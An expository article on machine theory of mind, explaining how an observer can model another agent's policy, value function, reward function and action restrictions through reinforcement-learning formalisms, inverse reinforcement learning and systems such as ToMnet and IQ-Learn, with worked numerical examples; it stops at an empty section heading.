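# Modelling another agent from its behaviour: policy, value function, reward function and action restrictions

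## What there is to model in another agent

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states, such as purposes, beliefs and knowledge, to oneself and to others. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has this capacity, called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because whoever infers them can use them to predict what another individual will do. Machine theory of mind is an artificial system's ability to model another agent's goals, beliefs or decision rules and to use the model for prediction. The agent that builds the model is the observer, and the agent it models is the target. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car, the observer, that has to judge whether a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed the car.

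Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network, ToMnet, to model other agents from observed behaviour alone. They value such a model for its use in prediction and planning, whether or not it matches the agent's internal workings, since people understand each other without estimating the activity of anyone's neurons. The field has not settled on a formal definition of machine theory of mind. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, criticises researchers for mostly choosing a technique first and leaving the concept undefined, and he proposes a definition.

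An observer can model what the target does, what it expects to gain, what it wants, or what it cannot or will not do. All four have an exact mathematical meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. They fit this framework because, as Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, cognitive scientists often treat people as observers who see others as utility maximisers, seeking the most reward at the least cost, and reinforcement learning rests on much the same picture.

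### The decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a decision problem with five parts: a set of states; a set of actions A(s) available in each state s; the probability T(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s; a reward function R(s,a); and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

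The reward is a single number that represents what the agent wants. This relies on the assumption that one number can represent any goal, which the textbook calls the reward hypothesis. The discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, and the one after that by γ². If γ is 0, the agent cares only about its next reward.

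An action restriction is a limit on which actions the target can or will take, and it enters the mathematics through the set A(s). The limit may come from inability, a rule, a safety requirement or a choice made by whoever formulates the problem. Sutton and Barto, for example, describe a can-collecting robot whose battery level is either high or low. When the level is low, the robot may search, wait or recharge. When it is high, they allow it only to search or wait, because they consider recharging at that level always foolish. The robot could still drive to its charger, so this restriction reflects a judgement about the action's value.

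A policy π(a|s) is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Given a policy, the value function is the total discounted reward the agent expects, either from a state,

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s, follow π ],

or from an action taken in that state,

Q(s,a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π ].

V is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. For an agent that acts as well as possible, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

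Q\*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max Q\*(s′,a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ in A(s′). In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best thing the agent can do afterwards. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023) has the equation in nearly this form and reads the optimal policy straight off it: in each state, take the action with the highest Q\*.

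### From values to behaviour

Few targets behave that well, so an observer needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the target gets from values to actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists three standard ones. The target may act optimally; it may be Boltzmann-rational; or it may trade expected reward against keeping its own behaviour as random as possible, which is the maximum causal entropy model. A Boltzmann-rational target chooses better actions more often, but not always:

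π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/τ), or for short π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/τ).

The number τ is the temperature. As it falls towards zero the best action becomes certain, and as it rises all available actions become equally likely. Only differences in value matter, since an amount added to every Q cancels out. The sum runs over the available actions A(s) alone, as it does in Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper they first presented in 2016. An available action therefore keeps some probability however little it is worth, while an action outside A(s) has none and the remaining actions share the whole. (Notation varies confusingly. Ho and colleagues also divide Q by their parameter but name it an inverse temperature, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) has a "temperature" that multiplies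 Q. With τ as the divisor, hot means noisy.)

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) supports the rule as a description of behaviour by citing its record in explaining how people bet and which adverts they look at. It also cites a derivation by Ortega and Braun (2013), on which the rule is the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent and can put only limited effort into finding out which actions are best. The same paper mentions an objection about irrelevant alternatives that goes back to Debreu (1960). Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and a berry, and somebody adds a second, identical berry as a separate action. Under the rule, the agent's chance of taking a berry rises from 1/2 to 2/3, though its preferences have not changed. People also err in systematic ways, which the rule treats as noise. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022)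 argues that if the rule cannot explain a person's behaviour even when the observer knows the reward, an observer who relies on it has no hope of inferring the right reward. The rule is still widely used, and it has the advantage of turning values into probabilities with a single free parameter.

The whole chain then runs as follows:

reward, dynamics, discount factor and available actions → values → policy → observed actions

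In the set-up of Rabinowitz and colleagues, the observer has full access to the states and the target's actions, but none to the target's rewards, parameters or policy. How much it can infer about these from behaviour is a large, separate question. The set-up also assigns the reward function, the discount factor and what the agent can see to the agent, and the states, actions and transitions to the world.

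Action restrictions do not fit neatly into that division. In the grid worlds where ToMnet operates, every agent has the same five moves, so the action set can be treated as part of the environment. If only the target cannot turn left, it needs its own action set. Sutton and Barto would assign some such limits to the environment, since they place anything the agent cannot change at will outside the agent, including a robot's motors and an animal's muscles. Their rule works for a lame leg but less well for a self-imposed limit, such as a promise not to turn left.

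### An apple and a berry

An agent stands between an apple on its left and a berry on its right. It takes one step, eats what it finds, and the episode ends, so the value of each action is simply the reward for the fruit. The temperature is 1. Three different targets might be standing there:

| Target | Apple | Berry | Available actions | Chance of going right | Expected reward, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
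| Indifferent | 1 | 1 | left, right | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prefers berry | 1 | 2 | left, right | 0.731 | 1.731 |
| Restricted | 1 | 1 | right only | 1 | 1 |

The figure of 0.731 comes from the Boltzmann rule: e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.389 / 10.107. The target that prefers the berry has an expected value a little below the maximum of 2, because it takes the apple about 27% of the time. The restricted target likes both fruits equally but can move in only one direction. An observer sees only a sequence of steps, such as right, right, left, right, and not the table.

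In longer problems, a restriction also affects choices made before the target reaches it. Suppose a gate stands one step before the fork, passing it earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. For an optimal target that values the berry at 2 and the apple at 1, passing the gate is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the right-hand path to the berry is closed, passing the gate is worth only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, although the target likes each fruit as much as before. If something worth 1.2 lies on the near side of the gate, the target will now stay there, and an observer at the gate will see its behaviour change because of a restriction at the fork.

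### What a partner gains from the model

Prediction matters for cooperation because the best action often depends on what the other agent will do. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with a one-sided assurance game, a game in which one player needs reassurance about the other. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
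|---|---|---|
| Row chooses C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row chooses D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better with C whatever Row does. Row does equally well on either problem as long as they both work on it. Let p be the probability Row assigns to Column choosing C. Row then expects 1.1p − 0.1 from C and 1 − p from D, so C is better only if p exceeds 11/21 (about 0.524). If Row knows nothing about Column's payoffs and sets p to one half, it will choose D. Column will choose C, so Row will get 0 and Column 0.5, whereas each would have got 1 if Row had also chosen C.

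Knowing Column's payoffs fixes this, even if Row doesn't believe that Column is perfectly rational. Suppose Row assumes that Column is Boltzmann-rational at temperature 1 and expects Row to choose C or D with equal probability. Column's value is then 0.75 for C and 0 for D, so p is 0.679 and Row chooses C. Row would go back to D only if the temperature rose to about 7.9.

Knowing another agent's payoffs is not always enough to predict what it will do. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, and one who tries it alone does worst. The outcome is stable if they both hunt stag or if they both hunt hare, so each hunter can know the other's payoffs and still not know which outcome the other expects. Dafoe and colleagues suggest communication as a way to solve this problem.

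Row needs a probability for Column's next action, and can model any of four things to get one. It can model Column's policy, and predict from how often Column takes each action in each state. It can model Column's value function, and predict that Column will tend to go where it expects to gain most. It can model Column's reward function, usually through inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from observed behaviour), and work out what an agent with that reward function would do. Or it can model Column's action restrictions, and exclude from its predictions whatever Column cannot or will not do.

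Dafoe and colleagues hold that agents need only understand the other agent's strategy, or policy, well enough to find and sustain cooperation. They doubt that an observer can usually infer this policy from behaviour alone, because most games allow far too many strategies to search and the other agent may have reasons to mislead. They advise understanding the causes of the behaviour, including beliefs as well as preferences.

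### Beliefs as a hidden cause

A target calculates its values from what it believes about the world. Premack and Woodruff already distinguished wanting from knowing. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a human actor struggling to get at bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials. They suggested that Sarah attributed to the actor both a purpose and the knowledge of how to achieve it, but allowed that she might have attributed only the purpose and chosen what she would have done herself. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. Twenty years later, Heyes (1998) judged in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* that work on apes had made no substantial progress on whether they have concepts such as "want" and "know".

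Psychologists test whether children understand that a person's beliefs can differ from the facts. In the Sally-Anne test, which Mao and colleagues describe, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. An observer who models only what Sally wants and where the toy is will wrongly predict that she looks in the box.

A false belief can also look like an odd preference. If the indifferent target wrongly believes that somebody has taken the apple, it expects 0 from going left and 1 from going right. At temperature 1, it then goes right with probability 0.731, exactly as often as the target that prefers the berry. If it instead wrongly believes that the left-hand path is closed, it always goes right, as the restricted target does.

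Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a simulation around this confusion in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. Their simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places. All of the places are open, but a pedestrian may believe that some are closed and go elsewhere, often to a similar place. The model gets a clue when a pedestrian breaks a habit, because a regular visitor who stops coming may think the place has closed. They trained the model on the pedestrians' true beliefs, which are available in a simulation but not in the real world. They don't claim that behaviour alone would reveal these beliefs, since any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of belief and desire.

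According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), methods for inferring rewards generally take information about the environment as given, and none of them tries to recover an agent's whole mental state from its policy. An observer that also assumes the target sees the environment correctly will misread behaviour caused by the target's false beliefs as evidence of what it wants.

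## Predicting the other agent's policy directly

An observer that knows the target's policy can work out its own best action without knowing anything else about the target. In the game between the two researchers, Row only had to know whether Column would choose C with a probability above 11/21. Column's payoffs helped Row to estimate that probability, but a reliable record of Column's choices would have done as well. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, set out the general calculation. With one other agent, whose policy the observer knows, it comes to

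E(a) = Σ π(b|H) Q(a,b),

where a is the observer's action, b is the target's action, H is the history of the interaction so far, and Q(a,b) is the observer's own expected return from that pair of actions if it plays well afterwards. The sum runs over the target's possible actions, and the observer picks the a with the highest E(a). The target's reward function does not appear. The policy depends on the history, and not only on the present state, because the target may react to what the observer did earlier.

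Actions are also usually easier to observe than what an agent wants. Sometimes they too have to be inferred. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of the field, gives the example of a robot soccer player that sees the ball change position and has to infer that somebody passed it. But an observer inferring a reward function needs the actions too, and must also assume something like Boltzmann rationality. An observer that models only the policy doesn't need that assumption, so it can treat a careful planner, a poor chess player and a person following a habit in the same way.

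### Counting actions

The oldest method is fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951. Each player assumes the other chooses actions with fixed probabilities and estimates them from how often the other has chosen each action. If Column has chosen C in six rounds out of ten, Row sets p to 0.6 and chooses C. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) applies the same idea to repeated negotiations by having a language model imitate an opponent's average past behaviour.

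Suppose the agent between the apple and the berry has gone right, towards the berry, three times. The raw frequency of 100% is too confident after so few moves. If the observer starts from a uniform prior, on which every probability of going right is equally likely, it predicts right with probability (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8. Now somebody swaps the fruit, so that the apple is on the right. An observer that pools all scenes still predicts right with probability 0.8. One that keeps a separate count for each scene has no data for this one and falls back on 0.5. The three targets would in fact behave as follows:

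| Target | Chance of going right before the swap | Chance of going right after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prefers berry | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Restricted | 1 | 1 |

The pooled count does fairly well on the restricted target and badly on the one that prefers the berry. If the observer counted fruits instead of directions, it would assign probability 0.2 to a move to the right after the swap, so it would do badly on the restricted target and fairly well on the other. Three moves in one scene give the observer no reason to choose either way of counting.

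Albrecht and Stone describe the same difficulty in general terms. Counting over too little of the history, or the wrong part of it, gives unreliable predictions, while counting over too much makes learning slow. If the target's choice may depend on the last n observations, each with m possible values, the observer may have to store mⁿ distributions. For five observations with ten values each, that is 100,000. Some methods search for the right part of the history automatically. Others borrow data from similar situations, but they need a definition of similarity, and the prediction in the example depends on whether the swapped scene counts as similar to the original.

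A more compact model is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that prescribes an action in each state and changes state according to what it observes. Carmel and Markovitch (1996) built an observer that revises its automaton whenever a prediction fails and looks for the smallest one that fits the observed behaviour. A large enough automaton can fit any behaviour by memorising it, but Albrecht and Stone report that finding the smallest is NP-complete, even if an approximate answer will do. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem without the running time becoming impractically long as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

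### A library of candidate policies

Type-based reasoning avoids building a policy from nothing. The observer starts with a library of candidate policies, called types, and asks which of them best explains the target's actions. An expert may write the types, or the observer may extract them from records of earlier agents. Each type θ has a prior probability P(θ), and Bayes' rule updates it:

Pr(θ|H) = P(θ) L(H|θ) / Σ P(θ′) L(H|θ′),

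where L(H|θ) is the product of the probabilities that θ gave to each action the target took. The observer then averages the types' predictions, weighted by these posterior probabilities, and puts the result in place of π in the formula for E(a). According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), this is the dominant way to infer the type of an unfamiliar teammate.

Suppose the library consists of the three targets, with equal priors. After three moves right, the likelihoods are 0.5³ = 0.125 for the indifferent type, 0.731³ = 0.391 for the one that prefers the berry and 1 for the restricted one. The posteriors are 0.082, 0.258 and 0.660, so the observer assigns probability 0.889 to another move right. If the target then goes left, the restricted type's posterior drops to zero and the predicted probability of a move right falls to 0.645.

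This observer can also predict what the target will do when the fruit changes places, because each type specifies the target's behaviour there. After seeing three moves right, it assigns probability 0.770 to the target moving right in the swapped scene. It could not get this number from the three moves alone. Whoever wrote the library worked out the behaviour in the new scene from what each target wants and can do, so the observer is relying on somebody else's model of rewards and restrictions.

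Albrecht and colleagues prove that the observer's predictions become arbitrarily accurate if the target keeps to one type, the library contains that type and no type has a prior of zero. Their proof extends a theorem that Kalai and Lehrer proved for repeated games in 1993. The observer can make accurate predictions without identifying the target's type. In one of their examples, the target chooses C as long as the observer chose C in the previous round. If the observer chose D, the target switches to D forever with probability λ, which is 0.1 for one type and 0.5 for the other. After the switch, the observer can predict every future action but will never know λ for certain.

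This result supports pure policy modelling, because it shows that an observer can predict behaviour well without knowing what produced it. But the guarantee covers only the play that occurs. If the observer always chooses C, both types behave identically, so it predicts perfectly but learns nothing about how risky choosing D would be. It would need λ to work that out.

The theorem's conditions also matter. Suppose a target randomly chooses each round between a type that always goes left and one that always goes right. Once it has gone both ways, each type has a likelihood of zero and the posterior is undefined. Albrecht and colleagues also tried adding the action probabilities instead of multiplying them, which handles this case but fails on simpler ones. If a target always goes right and the library contains "always right" and "either way with equal probability", the posteriors settle at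 2/3 and 1/3, so the observer keeps predicting right with probability 5/6, however long it watches.

The library may also lack the true type. Barrett and colleagues (2011) found that an observer could still do well in a pursuit game if the library held a sufficiently similar type. Albrecht and Stone warn, however, that the posterior cannot reveal a bad library. It always sums to one, so even if every type predicts poorly, the least bad one will look convincing. Albrecht and colleagues therefore add a statistical test of whether the target's actions could plausibly have come from a given type.

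### ToMnet

Rabinowitz and colleagues replaced the hand-made library with a population of agents and trained a neural network, ToMnet, on their behaviour. ToMnet has three parts. The character net compresses the target's behaviour in past episodes into a short list of numbers, the character embedding. The mental-state net uses this embedding and the current episode so far to produce a second embedding, which represents the target's present state of mind. The prediction net uses both embeddings and the current scene to output probabilities for the target's next action, which objects it will consume by the end of the episode, and where it will spend its time.

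The training is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. In each training example, the network receives some of an agent's past behaviour and has to predict what that agent does in a new maze. Training adjusts all three parts together to reduce the prediction errors. Over many agents, the network's weights come to encode what the population has in common, which serves as a prior, while the embeddings encode what is particular to one agent and play the role of a posterior. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this amortised inference because the heavy computation happens once, during training, and a new agent then requires only a quick pass through the network.

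"Machine Theory of Mind" first tested ToMnet on agents that ignored their surroundings. Each agent had fixed probabilities for its five moves (up, down, left, right and stay), drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. The distribution's parameter α sets how predictable the agents are. At α = 0.01 an agent nearly always makes the same move, while at α = 3 most agents mix their moves. For each value of α, ToMnet trained on 1,000 agents and was given between zero and ten single moves by each. The exact Bayesian probability of a move seen n times out of N is (n + α)/(N + 5α). After one move to the left, the probability of another is therefore 0.96 at α = 0.01 but only 0.25 at α = 3. ToMnet's predictions closely matched the exact Bayesian ones.

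It did worse on a species it had not trained on. The size of the loss can be worked out for an exact Bayesian observer that has seen one move and has the wrong α. The figures below are expected divergences between the true and predicted probabilities, in nats, where zero is perfect:

| Observer's prior | Tested on predictable agents (α = 0.01) | Tested on mixed agents (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.01 | 0.15 | 2.02 |
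| α = 3 | 1.33 | 0.12 |

The wrong prior makes the error about nine times larger in one direction and about seventeen times larger in the other. When ToMnet was trained on both species together, it learned a prior that covered both and adjusted its predictions once it was given the agent's moves.

The next agents pursued goals in mazes on an 11 × 11 grid. Each maze contained four objects, and almost all of an agent's reward came from reaching one of them. Each move carried a penalty of 0.01, and the agents planned optimally. Given an agent's behaviour in a single earlier maze, ToMnet predicted its next move, chosen object and route, and these predictions qualitatively matched what the agent did. Even without any past behaviour, ToMnet's predictions were better than chance, because all these agents behave alike in some situations, such as moving out of a corner. Rabinowitz and colleagues then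 raised the penalty to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents, which generally took the nearest object as a result. ToMnet predicted that an agent that had made a long detour to an object would seek the same object from anywhere in the new maze, and mostly predicted that an agent that had taken the nearest object would again take the nearest one.

The experimenters gave the network no information about rewards. When they limited the character embedding to two numbers, the agents still separated visibly by favourite object, even when the network was trained only to predict the next move. A model of behaviour can therefore learn preferences without representing them as a reward function, at least when every agent in the population pursues a goal efficiently.

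A harder test used agents that had themselves learned by deep reinforcement learning. Blind agents perceived only their last action and reward. A second species saw a 5 × 5 window but had no memory, and a third had both the window and a memory. They earned the most by reaching a subgoal first and then their preferred object. ToMnet trained on 120 agents and predicted the behaviour of 120 others, after seeing each in four earlier mazes. The table gives its average losses on the new agents, and lower is better:

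| Parts of ToMnet in use | Next action | Objects consumed | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net alone | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With mental-state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| With both, but character embeddings shuffled between agents | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |

For the next action, a loss of 1.12 corresponds to giving the true move a typical probability of 0.33, and a loss of 0.73 corresponds to 0.48. Guessing evenly among the five moves would give a loss of 1.61, so an observer given the wrong agent's character did slightly worse than guessing. ToMnet also revealed that the agents without memory fell into two groups, which its makers had missed. One group followed walls by the right-hand rule and the other by the left-hand rule. However, the 120 new agents differed from the training agents only in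 the random seeds used to train them, so the result shows that ToMnet can handle new individuals but not whether it can handle new kinds of agent.

The false-belief test was based on the Sally-Anne story. An agent saw its preferred object, walked away to reach the subgoal, and might then have to come back. When it reached the subgoal, the experimenters sometimes swapped the objects. The agent became much less likely to turn back towards the old location if the swap was in view, but its next move did not change if the swap was out of view. ToMnet, which received the whole maze as input, predicted this pattern for agents that were not in its training data, although it separated the two cases less sharply and predicted that distant swaps would have some effect. Its predictions were much the same when it was trained without swaps. ToMnet could thus predict where a mistaken agent would go without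 anyone programming in the idea of a belief. To get explicit statements of what an agent believed, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train ToMnet on the agents' own reports, and they doubt that this will work outside a simulation.

All these targets acted alone. ToMnet never had to predict how a target would react to another agent, and no agent used ToMnet's predictions to choose an action. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this an important next step.

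### Learned models since ToMnet

In some later systems, the observer is also a player in the game. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends ToMnet to teams, using a single model to predict several types of agent from the viewpoints of different observers. The review of opponent modelling in *SOM* (2026) lists systems that identify an opponent from the observer's local information instead of ToMnet's full view of the world. It also describes a system that keeps generating new opponents to train against, which addresses the dependence on a fixed population.

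Others have changed what the network predicts. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) deals with partners that have never acted together on the task. Its network predicts a partner's intentions, which it chooses from a fixed list that includes, for example, picking up an onion in the cooking game Overcooked. The network learns to do this from intention labels that the game supplies, so it doesn't rely on actions alone.

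*StratFormer* (2026) addresses the risk that the model of the opponent is wrong. In games with hidden information, a best response to a predicted policy earns the most if the prediction is right but can lose badly if it is wrong. An equilibrium strategy limits losses but earns less than it could against weak players. StratFormer first plays near the equilibrium while it learns to predict the opponent's actions, then moves towards a best response, going further against opponents that are easy to exploit. It gained against most opponents and stayed close to equilibrium safety against strong play.

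Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, returned to explicit types but had a language model write them. In their method, ROTE, the model writes short Python programs that could explain what the target has done. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule, using a likelihood that gives probability 1 − ε to the action a program predicts and divides ε among the other actions. The authors argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, so one can predict what somebody will do at a crosswalk without knowing where they are going.

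ROTE was tested in a grid world on ten scripted agents and on people who acted out the same scripts. It predicted actions more accurately than a network that imitated recorded behaviour, a language model that guessed directly, and AutoToM, which infers goals and beliefs and then plans from them. It predicted human players about as accurately as the 25 people who tried the same task, though people were better at anticipating goals such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In another test, ROTE watched a scripted agent for 20 steps and then predicted ten more in a different scene, without being able to revise its programs. It lost some accuracy but was still more accurate than the alternatives.

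In the swapped-fruit example, "go right" and "go to the berry" are both short programs that fit three moves to the right. ROTE can apply either program to the new scene, where one more move will usually favour one over the other. Before that move, ROTE's prediction depends on the prior it gives each program, much as ToMnet's depends on whether it was trained on agents that love berries or agents that cannot turn left.

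### Whether behaviour is enough to learn a strategy

Dafoe and colleagues raise doubts about learning a strategy from behaviour alone, partly because there are so many strategies to search. Even an agent with no memory, choosing among five moves on each square of a single 11 × 11 grid, has 5¹²¹ deterministic policies, which is more than 10⁸⁴. An agent that also reacts to the past has far more.

The success of ToMnet suggests that an observer does not have to search all conceivable policies, only to tell apart those that occur, and agents with similar tasks and training tend to behave alike. This also weakens the objection from NP-completeness, which concerns the hardest automata anyone could construct. Some strategies are even designed to be easy to learn. Dafoe and colleagues themselves praise tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, for being clear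 to the players who face it.

This reply works as long as the target comes from a population like the one the observer has learned from. It is a weaker answer to another of their reasons, that a strategy is itself unobservable, because a strategy includes what the target would do in situations that have not arisen. As long as the observer cooperates, a player of tit-for-tat behaves exactly like one that always cooperates, and no amount of data from such play will distinguish them. The observer could defect once to find out. Albrecht and colleagues' planner can evaluate such a test, because it takes into account what each action might reveal, but the test may lose the observer future cooperation. Against the player that switches to D for ever, one trial of D ends cooperation with a probability of either 10% or 50%, and the observer does not know which.

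Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish maintaining a cooperative arrangement from reaching a new one. Experience helps with the first, since the players have seen what happens when they cooperate. If they have never cooperated, an observer has to predict the other's response from something besides its past actions in the same situation. The behaviour of similar agents may provide that evidence, if some of them have cooperated before.

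## Estimating the other agent's value function

A record of the target's choices may show that it goes right 73% of the time, but not how much it would mind going left. A value function gives a number to every available action, including those the target rarely takes. The difference between two actions' values is what the target can expect to lose by switching from one to the other. If the difference is small, a partner who wants the target to change its plans may need to offer only a small concession. An observer can calculate the difference from how often the target makes each choice, without working out the target's best plan.

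### Reading values from choices

For a Boltzmann-rational target, the probabilities of two actions a and a′ in the same state share a denominator, which disappears when the observer divides one by the other:

π(a|s) / π(a′|s) = exp( [Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)] / τ ).

Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) = τ · log[ π(a|s) / π(a′|s) ].

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) calls this step Hotz–Miller inversion, after the two economists who built an estimation method on it in 1993.

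The target that prefers the berry goes right with probability 0.731 and left with probability 0.269. The ratio of these probabilities is 2.718, and its natural logarithm is 1, so the difference in value between the berry and the apple equals the temperature. At temperature 1 the berry is worth 1 more than the apple, and at temperature 5 it is worth 5 more. From choices at the fork alone, the observer cannot tell whether the target has a weak preference and chooses carefully or has a strong preference and chooses erratically. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2023) interprets the inverse of the temperature as the level of rationality the observer attributes to the target.

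The estimate also needs a fair amount of data. If the target goes right 73 times out of 100, the estimated gap at temperature 1 is 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.55 to 1.44. If it goes right three times out of three, the estimated gap is infinite. For the restricted target, the estimate remains infinite however long the observer watches.

An observer that knows the gap can predict how the target will respond to an incentive, which a count of past choices alone doesn't allow. At temperature 1, a bonus of 1 for taking the apple should make the target choose each fruit half the time, and a bonus of 2 should make it choose the apple with probability 0.731.

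The meaning of the gap depends on why the target's choices vary. Economists who study sequences of choices often assume that the target always takes the action it likes best at that moment, but that temporary influences hidden from the observer add a random amount to each option's appeal. Machine learning researchers more often assume that the target trades off reward against randomness in its own behaviour. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, both assumptions lead to the same choice probabilities, so no record of behaviour can distinguish them. Under the economists' assumption, a target that takes the apple preferred it on that occasion, so it has not made a mistake. The gap of 1 is then an average, and the target will sometimes lose nothing by going left.

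Reading the gaps from the data also saves a lot of computation. In Rust's 1987 method, the observer guesses a reward function, solves the whole planning problem for it, compares the solution with the target's choices, improves the guess and repeats. The computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the state. Hotz and Miller's method avoids this repeated planning. But to turn the gaps into complete values, it needs an estimate of how each action changes the state, which is hard to obtain when the state has many dimensions.

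### The missing level

The gaps leave one number undetermined in each state. The target has a 73.1% chance of going right whether the apple and the berry are worth 1 and 2, 101 and 102, or −1 and 0. An observer doesn't need to know which pair is correct to predict choices at this fork, but it does if the target can also stay where it is for a reward of 0. At temperature 1, the target will stay 9% of the time if the fruits are worth 1 and 2, and 42% of the time if they are worth −1 and 0.

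One solution is to find an anchor, an action whose reward the observer already knows. If the observer knows that the apple is worth 1 and the gap is 1, the berry is worth 2. Someone studying a bus company's maintenance decisions could use "replace the engine" as the anchor if they knew how much a replacement costs the company. Longer problems need an anchor in every state. They also require the transition probabilities and the discount factor, because the value of the anchor action includes the rewards that follow it. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that this information, together with the policy, is enough to determine Q.

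### From values to rewards

An observer with a complete Q can work backwards to the reward. The ordinary Bellman equation assumes that the target will take the best action in the next state. The soft Bellman equation replaces this maximum with a smoother function that suits a Boltzmann-rational target. At temperature 1 it is

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′), with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a).

This V is a soft value, which adds the randomness of the target's choices to its expected reward. At the fork it is log(e¹ + e²) = 2.313, made up of an expected reward of 1.731 and an entropy (a measure of randomness) of 0.582. Rearranging the equation gives the reward:

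R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The target earns no reward for passing the gate, which is one step before the fork. With a discount factor of 0.9, passing the gate has a Q-value of 0.9 × 2.313 = 2.082, where 2.313 is the value of the fork. Subtracting the discounted value of the fork from this Q-value gives the correct reward of 0. An observer that wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.5 subtracts only 1.157 and concludes that the target earns a reward of 0.925 for passing the gate.

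*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) bases a method called inverse soft-Q learning on this equation. Many earlier methods, such as GAIL, trained a reward function and a policy against each other, which is often unstable. IQ-Learn trains a single model of Q, then uses the Boltzmann rule to compute the policy and the rearranged equation to compute the reward. Training raises the implied reward of an expert's recorded actions while holding down the value of the starting states, and it can also penalise large rewards. After one demonstration of controlling a simulated humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, close to the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233. On Hopper, another simulated control task, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones.

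This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Kang shows that adding any amount to all the Q values in a state leaves IQ-Learn's fit to the data unchanged, so only the penalty on rewards determines the level of the Q values. At the fork, a weak penalty on squared rewards would give the apple a reward of −0.731 and the berry 0.269. These rewards differ by the right amount and correlate perfectly with the true rewards of 1 and 2, but they suggest that the target dislikes the apple. In longer problems the error can vary from state to state, a freedom known as potential shaping. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which prevents a simple transfer to other environments.

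Several newer methods also estimate Q first and the reward afterwards. GLADIUS (Kang et al., 2025) fits the target's choices while making the Bellman equation hold for an anchor action. It also learns the average value of the next state directly, so it doesn't need a separate model of the transitions. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) sets the level using an absorbing state, which an agent never leaves and whose value is zero. *RIZE* (2025) keeps IQ-Learn's correspondence between values and rewards but adapts the penalty, and *DO-IQS* (2025) applies the approach to decisions about when to stop. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a probability distribution over Q values and converts it into one over rewards, which also gives the observer a measure of its uncertainty. The conversion takes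 a single step, whereas going from rewards to values would require computationally intensive planning.

### Values that depend on another agent

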